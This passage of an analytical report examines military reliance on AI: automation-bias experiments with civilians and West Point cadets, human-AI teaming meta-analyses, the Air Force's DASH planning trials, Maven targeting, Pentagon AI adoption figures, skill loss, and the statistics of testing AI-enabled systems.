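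The comparison is good evidence that doctrine and training affect how much operators rely on automation, but it can't show how much each contributed. The Army had to plan for ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion than most aircraft. The Defense Science Board also blamed Patriot's displays and software, so better training alone might not have saved the Tornado. The Navy manual dates from three years after the *Vincennes* shooting, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. Under the manual, sailors also had to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came, a rule that could have led them to shoot down the Tornado too.

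Requiring a person to supervise doesn't solve the problem if the person has nothing to do but watch. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* argues that nobody can realistically watch automation work correctly for hours, then spot the one failure and take over. The Navy's sailors had a better chance of noticing an error when they were identifying tracks themselves.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

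Accidents show that people can misjudge when to rely on automation, but not how often they do so or who is most at risk. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) examined both questions by testing about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or to an adversary. They first learned a few identifying features, such as the shape of the tail, and did five practice rounds with feedback. In each of the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. They gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their minds.

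The recommendation came either from an AI algorithm or from a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. This gave eight conditions, plus a ninth in which participants received no advice.

Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index. The chance that a person changed their answer after AI advice was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Someone who has read a few articles about AI may expect a lot of it without knowing where it fails.

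Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score. People also followed the adviser more often when the instructions said it had been extensively tested, unless they distrusted AI in general.

These percentages include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they measure the influence of the advice rather than automation bias. Separately, among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI made better use of the algorithm's advice, with accuracy rising from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. This suggests that the fall from 25 to 16 percent does not mean knowledgeable people ignored good advice, at least in this group. But only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both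 quiz questions about AI correctly, so there is little data on the most knowledgeable.

The task was also very hard for the participants, who averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. The advice was right only about half the time. Patriot and Aegis crews, by contrast, were trained to identify aircraft and used systems that were usually right, which creates a much stronger temptation to stop checking.

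### Cadets and senior officers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of the cases counted, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians. On rounds where the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

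The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of cases. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice. Their counts cast doubt on this. They say they counted only easier rounds where the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. Each cadet had five easier rounds, AI advice came up four times out of nine, and random advice on a two-way choice contradicts the first answer half the time. That should give about 260 cases, but the study reports 516. If the extra cases are rounds where the cadet and the algorithm already agreed, the study counted cadets who kept a correct answer as having rejected correct advice. The finding about wrong advice is less affected, because cadets who already hold a wrong answer can't switch to it.

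West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, and people who can recognise an aircraft themselves need advice less. The civilians took part in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people.

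Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told its testing was incomplete. Considering test results is sensible, but the cadets had only a sentence in the instructions about the testing, and because of random assignment the "tested" adviser was no more accurate. A vendor's exaggerated claim could influence an officer in the same way.

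Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed serving officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about their attitudes to military AI. The officers rated their trust in hypothetical AI systems used in a large war, with nine features, such as precision, autonomy and civilian deaths, varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with people, 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust.

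These officers had clear views about which systems deserve trust, but the survey doesn't show whether they would catch a wrong recommendation. An officer who rates a fully autonomous system at 0.59 may still, when tired, approve everything it proposes.

The general pattern in the civilian results probably applies to the military, since what people were told about a system's testing influenced cadets as it did the wider public. The rates don't carry over well, because cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did. Experienced operators could do better than cadets because of their skill, or worse because of fatigue and routine. None of these studies observed serving operators using a fielded system over weeks of mostly correct output, when complacency would be most likely to develop.

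### Explanations, confidence scores and training

Developers often add explanations so that operators can spot bad reasoning. Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with tasks such as judging whether a product review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. In the formula, $w$ fell, but so did $c$. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, similarly found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

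An explanation is more useful if the operator can check it against other evidence. If the explanation for labelling a vehicle a launcher is that its engine is hot, the operator can check the thermal image. A coloured patch over the roof of a bus only shows which pixels affected the score, and the operator may take it as proof that the software found something there.

Confidence scores let operators concentrate on doubtful cases. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that people trusted the AI more when its score was higher. Their final decisions didn't become more accurate, though, because a low score helps only someone who knows something the AI doesn't. The scores also have to match how often the AI is right. An operator who paid attention to the confidence of the Air Force's targeting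 program would have accepted nearly all its mistakes, because the program was overconfident.

**Training on failures** has some experimental support. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The sample was small and the participants weren't soldiers. Such training can go too far and leave lasting doubt, as early errors did in the robotic mule experiments. Trainers would do better to show operators when the system fails, for instance with pictures of snow next to pictures of clear ground, so that they learn to distrust it in the conditions where it fails and use it in others.

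**Independent judgement** means operators record their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar designs that make people think before they accept advice. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. In their review, Romeo and Conti also favour designs that get people to verify outputs for themselves.

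Participants in both the nine-country study and the West Point study answered before receiving advice, which is a remedy for automation bias. The studies may therefore understate that bias in a system like Maven, where the analyst sees a box around the vehicle from the start.

If analysts had to search every image themselves, they would gain little from the software and couldn't keep up with a high targeting tempo. A unit could instead hide the software's answer in one out of every 20 cases, chosen at random. If someone later established the truth in those cases, the unit could compare the analysts' own accuracy with the software's. To measure $c$ directly, it could insert known errors into practice sessions and count how many the analysts reject.

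### Operators as animal handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people who work with autonomous and opaque AI in war should see themselves as handlers rather than users. He argues that a list of dos and don'ts is enough for a low-risk tool, but not for one people use to make life-and-death decisions under time pressure. Like dog handlers, who also depend on a partner whose reasoning they can't inspect, operators would need to know the system's strengths and limits well. The role also makes responsibility clear, because the handler answers for the results.

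Wood borrows a distinction from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman between performance trust, which concerns whether a partner is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A drone might find and hit enemy vehicles reliably while taking no account of civilians nearby. An army fighting another army might trust that drone, while a peacekeeping force would not. Surveys often use a single trust score, which would hide the reason for their disagreement.

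The model fits the evidence in one respect. Handlers learn what to expect from a dog by working with it in many conditions, including when it makes mistakes. This is close to the training on failures that Bahner and colleagues tested.

Wood accepts that machines differ from animals and treats the comparison as a starting point. Some of the differences matter a great deal for reliance. A dog changes slowly, but an update can change a model's behaviour overnight and make the operator's experience out of date. A tired or unsure dog often shows it, whereas a recognition model can give a snow-covered bus the same high confidence score as a launcher. A search dog's handler usually finds out within minutes whether the dog was right. Targeting staff may wait weeks to learn what a missile hit, or never learn, so they have little chance to correct their expectations.

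Wood's long-term aim is for people to regard these systems as collaborators, but that could encourage the kind of trust that Patriot crews had. Soldiers give human colleagues the benefit of the doubt partly because colleagues share their risks and can be ashamed of a mistake. Software doesn't share those risks or feel shame, so an operator who gives it the same benefit of the doubt may check it too little.

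Armed forces could adopt the training without describing AI as a collaborator. They could certify operators on a specific version of a system after practice that includes its known failures, then retest them when an update changes the system's behavior. Under the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models, that could mean retesting operators several times a year.

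## Fitting AI into crews, staffs and units

Operators who know when to rely on AI still have to work as a crew or a staff. They pass tasks to one another and wait for approval, so a tool that saves one person an hour may only leave more work waiting for the next person. How much the unit gains depends on which tasks it gives the software, who checks the results and how people use the time they save.

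### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments used different scoring scales, so the team converted 370 results into a common measure called Hedges' g:

$$g = J\cdot\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}}-\bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

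The fraction is the difference between two average scores divided by $s$, the typical spread of individual scores. $J$ is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about five points.

People working with AI did better than people alone (average g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (average g = −0.23). On the researchers' measures, an organisation would usually have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

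A military force often can't do that. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the comparison with people alone is useful where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation, as they may for firing a weapon. In those cases, the second comparison shows how much performance the force loses by combining people and AI in the usual way.

In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the average g against the better performer was −0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text, it was 0.19. The difference was statistically significant, although the 34 results from creation tasks were too few to rule out an average of zero for those tasks. Deciding whether a vehicle is a tank is a decision task, and drafting an order is a creation task.

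Relative skill mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. One set of experiments gave people an AI system that was right 73 percent of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
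| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

To reach 90 percent on the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. That fits the joint-accuracy formula in the previous section, in which a more accurate system needs a more discerning checker.

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. They produced four results with a positive average of 0.22, which could easily be due to chance with so few results.

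Newer models have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Both figures were higher when people and AI divided the work.

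AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The result on dividing the work is a correlation, so other features of those experiments may explain it. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow, so developers have probably replaced many of the tested models since.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

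In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI planning tools in three experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. Software teams from several companies and one from the Air Force spent about two weeks building tools for one part of that job. Then, in Las Vegas, the battle managers worked through simulated battles.

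| Experiment | Task | People alone | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | Decide which actions are possible against an object, from attack to rescue | No times published | Crews with tools decided seven times faster |
| DASH-2, July | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September | Plan operations of several steps | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans workable | Under a minute; 97% workable for the best tool |

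In DASH-1, battle managers worked first without the tools and then with them in similar scenarios (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Practice may therefore account for some of the gain.

Accounts of the AI's performance in DASH-2 conflict. The software was as accurate as people, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). But in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who was on the team behind the experiments, said the AI plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon under cloudy skies.

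Both accounts could be true if the people also made many mistakes, but officials did not give the people's error rate. Even if the error rates were equal, there would be more bad AI plans to catch because the AI produces more plans. One company's tool produced valid recommendations about 70 percent of the time. If human planners did no better, three human plans would include about one bad plan, and ten AI plans would include about three.

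Officials also gave different figures for speed. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said the machines were 16 times faster. Claude's figures work out to 120 times faster for a set of plans, or 400 times faster per plan. Ohlund added that two companies' tools had each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, far more than any crew could read. The tools ranked their solutions, so the quality of the first few matters much more than the total or the average.

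The 97 percent figure comes from DASH-3, which tested tools from six companies and one Air Force team, with battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain. The Air Force both ran the experiment and judged the plans. Henley's Air Force release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, doesn't include the number of participants, the judges' names or an average across the seven tools.

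The comparison therefore sets the best of seven tools against a typical human result. Picking the top scorer inflates its score, because the highest score is partly luck. If each tool had an 80 percent chance of producing a workable plan and the judges saw 20 plans from each, the best would still score about 91 percent on average. Luck can't explain the whole gap between 97 percent and the human result of 48 percent, but it makes 97 percent a poor estimate of how the winning tool would do next time.

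The human score was also unusually low because the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The problems included protecting a drifting Navy ship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but under time pressure people forgot or misremembered parts of them. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could use them, which a staff in a real crisis might not have time to do.

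The simulation also handled weather poorly, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. DASH-3 is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the weather errors Claude had found two months earlier. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operations.

DASH-3 was an experiment on human-machine teaming, but the Air Force published scores only for people and for one tool, not for plans that people made with a tool's help. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, said some outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. It is unclear from the meta-analyses whether her corrections would have improved on the best tool's plans. People and AI together do relatively well on creation tasks such as planning, but they usually do worse than the AI alone when it is much better than people alone, as it was in DASH-3.

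### From one step to a whole operation

Generating plans is one of 13 steps in producing an order that a force can carry out. If each step took people 19 minutes, the whole process would take a little over four hours. Cutting one step to a minute would save 18 minutes, or 7 percent of the total.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three AI tools from different companies in sequence. The first identified objects, the second matched them with suitable forces and the third generated plans. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could now complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). His estimate covers only speed, and the Air Force was still analysing the data when he gave it.

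If each of the three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole sequence is right 73 percent of the time. At 70 percent each, the sequence is right 34 percent of the time. A person who checks the list of objects before the next tool uses it can stop an error early, but every check uses some of the time the tools save.

### Dividing the task

A good division of labor gives software the parts that people do slowly or badly under pressure. In a CSET policy brief, *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, Sweeney (2025) gives the example of four fighters protecting a valuable aircraft. At least two must stay with it while the others refuel, and the tanker has just moved.

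The arithmetic is simple but easy to get wrong in a cockpit. Let $T$ be the flight time to the tanker and $R$ the time a pair needs to refuel. The second pair has to wait while the first flies out, refuels and returns, and then has to reach the tanker itself. When the first pair leaves, the second therefore needs fuel for

$$(2T+R)+T = 3T+R$$

plus a reserve. With $T$ at 10 minutes and $R$ at 15, that is 45 minutes of fuel. If the tanker moves six minutes further away, the requirement rises by 18 minutes to 63. A busy pilot who adds only six or 12 minutes would send the first pair too late. Software can redo the sum every time the tanker moves, and the pilots can watch for enemy aircraft instead.

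Sweeney also cites four military officers who argued in 2021 that machines do better on simple problems and people on complex ones. DASH-3 seems to contradict them, since software did better on problems that were hard for trained people. But Sweeney says people handle less complexity as their workload grows, while a machine's ability stays the same. The DASH-3 crews had too much to read in too little time, and the documents supplied most of the facts the software needed. A crisis in which nobody has written down the important facts would be a harder test for software.

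### Workload and approval

Generating plans faster helps only if people can check them quickly. In DASH-2, people needed 16 minutes to make three plans. A crew that receives ten AI plans after eight seconds saves time only if it checks each in less than about 95 seconds. If the crew checks just the top three, it has more than five minutes for each, but then it relies on the software to rank the plans.

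Some plans take longer to check than to write. A battle manager considers cloud cover while choosing a weapon, but someone checking a plan written by software has to work out which conditions the software might have left out. Subtle errors also take more expertise to find, so a unit divides the work badly if it has software draft plans and its most junior member check them.

Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected workload data in DASH. Elizabeth Frost, who led a 2026 experiment for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free an operator's attention, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Her statement included no figures. A useful measurement would cover the whole crew, because a tool can reduce the planner's workload while increasing the supervisor's.

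Approval can become the new bottleneck. Ohlund pointed out that a battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare options for a general. If a general needed ten minutes for each decision, six requests an hour would leave him no time for other work, so he would either delay some or approve them with less thought.

The unit has to change its procedures along with its software. It might let a captain approve low-risk requests, send the general only the best two options, or limit how many plans the tool generates. If it changes nothing, Sochia may lose the time he saved while his five or six taskings wait for a signature.

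### Interface and handover

In DASH-2 the tools showed battle managers a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. Company developers sat beside the managers during 45-minute simulations and changed the software in response to their comments. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said this taught the companies to "speak the language" of the job. He also saw tools give inaccurate results or fail to recognise a certain kind of message, which he took to mean that the Air Force needed to organise its data better.

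The reasons gave battle managers more confidence in the rankings, but explanations can also make people accept wrong answers, as the previous section described. A list of assumptions is easier to check. If a plan listed "requires clear sky over the target", a battle manager whose weather report showed cloud could reject it in seconds.

**Handover** is when a person takes over work that the software has begun, such as when a data link fails. Besides the latest plan, the crew then needs to know which orders the software has already sent and which it only proposed, for instance if it had reserved the same tanker for three possible missions. A unit can prepare by keeping a current list of sent orders outside the tool and by practising a sudden shutdown halfway through a task.

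People can also take over when they shouldn't. The War Zone reported that in a DARPA test of AI assistants for fighter pilots, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Practice in a simulator can show pilots what the software is about to do and why, before they have to decide at high speed whether to let it act.

### Scarlet Dragon and the 20-person targeting cell

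The 18th Airborne Corps has been fitting AI into its work since 2020, when its commander told it to become the Army's first "AI-enabled corps", according to MeriTalk (2024). That year it began an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon with a tabletop exercise in the basement of its headquarters. By the 2026 series, according to the Department of War, the corps was holding three exercises a year with other services, government agencies and companies.

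The early exercises practised one process, in which software searched surveillance data for possible targets and the staff passed them digitally to a unit that could fire. Later exercises involved more of the force. In one, an artillery brigade loaded a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft while receiving target data through Maven.

CSET's 2024 study *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how soldiers and a group of technology companies used these exercises to develop the Maven Smart System, with support from senior leaders. Unlike a single demonstration, repeated exercises let soldiers find a fault in one exercise, see in the next whether the companies had fixed it, and change their own procedures in between.

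The best-known claim about Maven's results, reported by Tom's Hardware, is that about 20 people using it matched the output of a targeting cell of 2,000. This comparison didn't come from a trial in which two groups worked on the same targets, one with the software and one without.

The claim also leaves out the number of wrongly identified targets, and it counts only the 20 soldiers in the cell. They relied on people outside it to label images, maintain the software and run the cloud servers. If 200 such people worked on the system full time, the ratio would be about 9 to 1, not 100 to 1. That would still be a large saving in staff, and the corps's continued use of Maven suggests that its staff find the system worthwhile.

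In Federal News Network's *Scarlet Dragon exercises, Maven Smart System paving the way for AI adoption*, Emelia Probasco of CSET asked how other units could make this process routine. The corps had several years, its commander's backing and access to large technology companies, all of which a battalion with a new GenAI.mil login lacks.

### Technical teams inside units

The Pentagon created the GenAI.mil Task Force to bring some of that help to ordinary units. Army Captain Ryan Hetrick and Air Force Captain Anthony McHugh lead it. Its members have worked inside the 82nd Airborne Division and the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). They look for slow tasks and build AI agents to do them.

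Hetrick said in November 2026 that his team had worked in a tent at Fort Campbell with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division and built an agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reported. The team then enlisted the cyber officers involved to help spread the tool. Hetrick also said an agent for the football World Cup had cut the time for a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

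These are a developer's own figures. Hetrick gave no error rates for the old and new methods, and it is unclear from the public account whether the 15 hours include the time soldiers spend checking the agent's work. The agent's value also depends on how often the task comes up. A unit that does it monthly would save about 1,000 hours a year, or half of one person's working time. If it comes up once a year, building the agent may have taken more time than it saves.

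The approach still has a clear advantage over giving everyone a chatbot. A developer in the tent can see that soldiers copy the same table into three systems, a step so routine that they may not think to mention it. If the developer's agent leaves out a column, the soldiers can report it the same afternoon.

Official praise for other uses is weaker evidence. Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon official, recalled that a short-staffed team used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and called the report the best it had written in five years, but the team was judging its own work. A better test would have been to ask members of Congress or their staff to find errors in that report and an older one, without telling them which was which.

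### Access, use and effect

The 1.5 million users that Emil Michael announced in May 2026 are about half of the department's roughly three million people. Most of them were on GenAI.mil, which had more than 1.3 million users, Smith reported. The count partly reflects compliance, because the Pentagon had ordered its people to use the site and the Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps had made it their default.

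The rate of growth is also uncertain. Michael said the department had about 80,000 users a year earlier, but The War Zone quoted him in 2025 as saying that fewer than 50,000 people used AI in their jobs. Growth was about 19-fold measured from the first figure and at least 30-fold from the second. He may have counted different things, such as accounts and regular users.

Far more people can have access to an AI tool than use it in ways that affect their unit's performance. In a hypothetical logistics unit of 1,000 people, everyone has an account, 600 log in once, and 150 use the tool every week. If 100 of those weekly users polish emails with it and 50 find missing spare parts, only the 50 are likely to affect how many vehicles run. To check that effect, an outsider would still have to compare the number of working vehicles with that in a similar unit without the tool.

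Glassman said the department had deployed 100,000 AI agents during the war with Iran to help with extra work after staff cuts. That figure doesn't show how many agents completed a useful task or how much correction their work needed.

The department could cheaply measure a tool's effect while rolling it out. It could randomly choose which battalions get the tool first, then compare their results with those of the battalions still waiting. That comparison is no longer possible once every battalion has the tool.

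### Talent and the spread of small tools

Sweeney argues that the Air Force will gain more from many modest uses of AI than from a few spectacular ones. He draws on the history of general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Countries, he says, gained more economic advantage from spreading an invention through many industries than from inventing it first. To do this, they needed enough engineers who understood the technology and worked in the industries that used it.

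His brief follows an imaginary AI engineer in a fighter squadron. She starts with paperwork such as schedules, because pilots miss planning meetings while they write them. Then she automates draft briefings and the search for weapon settings. She builds tools that pilots use in flight only after she knows the squadron's work well. She also watches for misuse, as squadron intelligence staff already do when they play the enemy during mission planning. Pilots would first try a new fuel-planning tool on a short flight, where they could land early if it was wrong, rather than over an ocean.

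Sweeney recommends a special career path for such engineers and a senior leader who understands technology, operations and purchasing. That leader would stay six to ten years, long enough to see projects through. He also wants the Air Force to work harder to keep the people who build and use these systems.

The argument is plausible, and the accounts of Scarlet Dragon and the task force fit it. But the squadron is hypothetical, and the history of electricity can't show how many engineers an air force needs. Embedding enough of them would be difficult. Michael said the department couldn't match commercial pay, though it had hired several hundred recent graduates. Even with 1,000 embedded engineers, there would be only one for every 1,500 AI users. Hetrick's method of training local enthusiasts would help those engineers support more users.

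Small tools also need someone to maintain them. An agent that one engineer builds for one squadron may stop working when a form changes, and by then she may have moved to another base. If 50 squadrons each build a scheduling agent, the service has 50 programs to secure and update. Sweeney proposes that engineers share problems across units and that leaders turn the best solutions into common tools. This adds delay, but it leaves someone responsible for repairs.

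### Keeping skills for when the system is lost

An enemy can jam a data link, and administrators may have to shut down a network they think an intruder has entered. People then need to do the work themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues could not draw conclusions about skill retention from the pooled experiments, so those experiments can't show how well people would manage.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. A targeting analyst may similarly remember how to use the old software but be slow to decide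 where to look.

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. After the introduction, the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28 to 22 percent. The researchers compared records from before and after the change, so differences between patients or in working conditions may explain part of the fall.

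New staff, by contrast, may never learn the skill at all. The Army's chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, answers questions about waivers that they used to take to experienced colleagues. This saves senior recruiters time, but it also removes many of the conversations in which junior recruiters would have learned how their seniors think through an unusual case.

Practicing without Maven can keep a small cell's skills up, but the cell will still have too few people to match its usual output. If 20 people really do the work of 2,000 with Maven, the same 20 might manage about 1 percent of it by hand. A corps that relies on such a small cell needs a plan for losing Maven, such as a short list of the most important targets and the names of trained people it can call in. It can test the plan by switching Maven off during an exercise and counting how many targets the cell identifies correctly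 in an hour.

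## Testing before and after fielding

Test and evaluation uses trials and analysis to establish what a system can do and where it fails. Switching Maven off during an exercise is one such trial, but it comes late, after a corps already depends on the software. Testers find faults more cheaply if they start when someone first writes down what the system is for.

### From a requirement to a fielded tool

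An army might want software that finds missile launchers in drone video. The requirement "find launchers accurately" is useless because nobody could say whether a tool had met it. A testable version might require a crew of three, using the tool on daylight video of bare or snowy ground, to find 80 percent of the launchers within ten minutes and report at most one false target for every five real ones. This sets a standard for the crew and the tool together. But if the standard leaves out decoys, the tool could pass every later test and fail in the first week of a war. One lesson in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) is that the metrics testers start with will not be the right ones.

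In laboratory tests, engineers run the model on stored images whose correct labels they know. They can test thousands of images in an hour, measure sensitivity and specificity separately for sand and snow, and repeat the same test on the next version. The results are reliable only if the training and test images are kept separate. If frames from one flight end up in both sets, some test images will be nearly identical to training images, and the score can overstate how well the model handles new ones. CDAO's staff told testers to hold some data back because "you will almost certainly get it wrong the first time".

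Engineers next test the integrated system, with the model running on the drone's own computer and connected to its camera, radio and display. They often compress a model to fit a small computer, which can change its outputs. These tests also expose faults between programs, such as the communication failures that a source blamed for the Navy's drone boat collisions. Simulation lets engineers test rare or dangerous conditions. But the operators in these tests are usually specialists who know the tool, so the tests provide little evidence of how a tired crew unfamiliar with it would perform. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers these early stages.

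In operational trials, ordinary soldiers use the tool while an opposing force hides launchers, sets out decoys and jams the radio. A summary of the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) lists maintainers, the help desk and cyber threats among the things a realistic setting may include. Testers can learn only at this stage whether a unit finds more launchers with the tool than without it. CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation, notes that technical measures of a module may not correlate with operational performance.

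Operational trials are too small to measure performance precisely. If an exercise includes 12 launchers and the crew finds ten, the detection rate is 83 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 52 to 98 percent. The opposing force also uses only the tricks it has thought of.

A senior official then weighs the test results, cost, schedule and need, and decides whether to field the tool. A tool that misses four launchers in ten may be worth having if the unit has nothing better. The official can also limit the tool's use, for example to daylight and bare ground.

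Monitoring continues after that decision, because the enemy, the weather and the model all change. Staff can count how often operators reject the tool's output and check whether new images still resemble the old ones. Accuracy is harder to track, because although analysts soon discover many false alarms, a launcher that both they and the software missed goes unrecorded unless someone finds it later. Hiding the software's answer in a random share of cases, as an earlier section suggested, would reveal some of these misses.

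### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system works with probability $R$ on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that it works $n$ times in a row is $R^n$. Testers who want to show reliability $R$ with confidence $C$ need a run of successes so long that a system of lower reliability would have had at most a $1-C$ chance of producing it:

$$R^n \le 1-C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

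To show 99 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence, testers need 299 trials without a failure, because $\ln(0.05)/\ln(0.99)$ is about 298.1. If one trial fails, they need more trials to support the same claim.

| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

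At two live flights a day, 299 trials would take five months and 2,995 would take about four years.

The 95 percent figure means that a system below 99 percent reliability would pass fewer than one such test in 20, not that a system that passes has a 95 percent chance of being good. Good systems often fail the test. One that works 99.5 percent of the time has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, so program managers have a reason to ask for longer tests that allow a few failures.

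The formula depends on two assumptions that military trials seldom meet. The trials must be independent, and they must represent the conditions of use.

Three hundred images aren't 300 independent trials if they come from ten flights, because images from one flight share the same light, ground and camera. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

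where $m$ is the number of images per flight and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same flight. With 30 images per flight and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 images are worth about 44 independent trials. A perfect score would then support a reliability of roughly 93 percent instead of 99.

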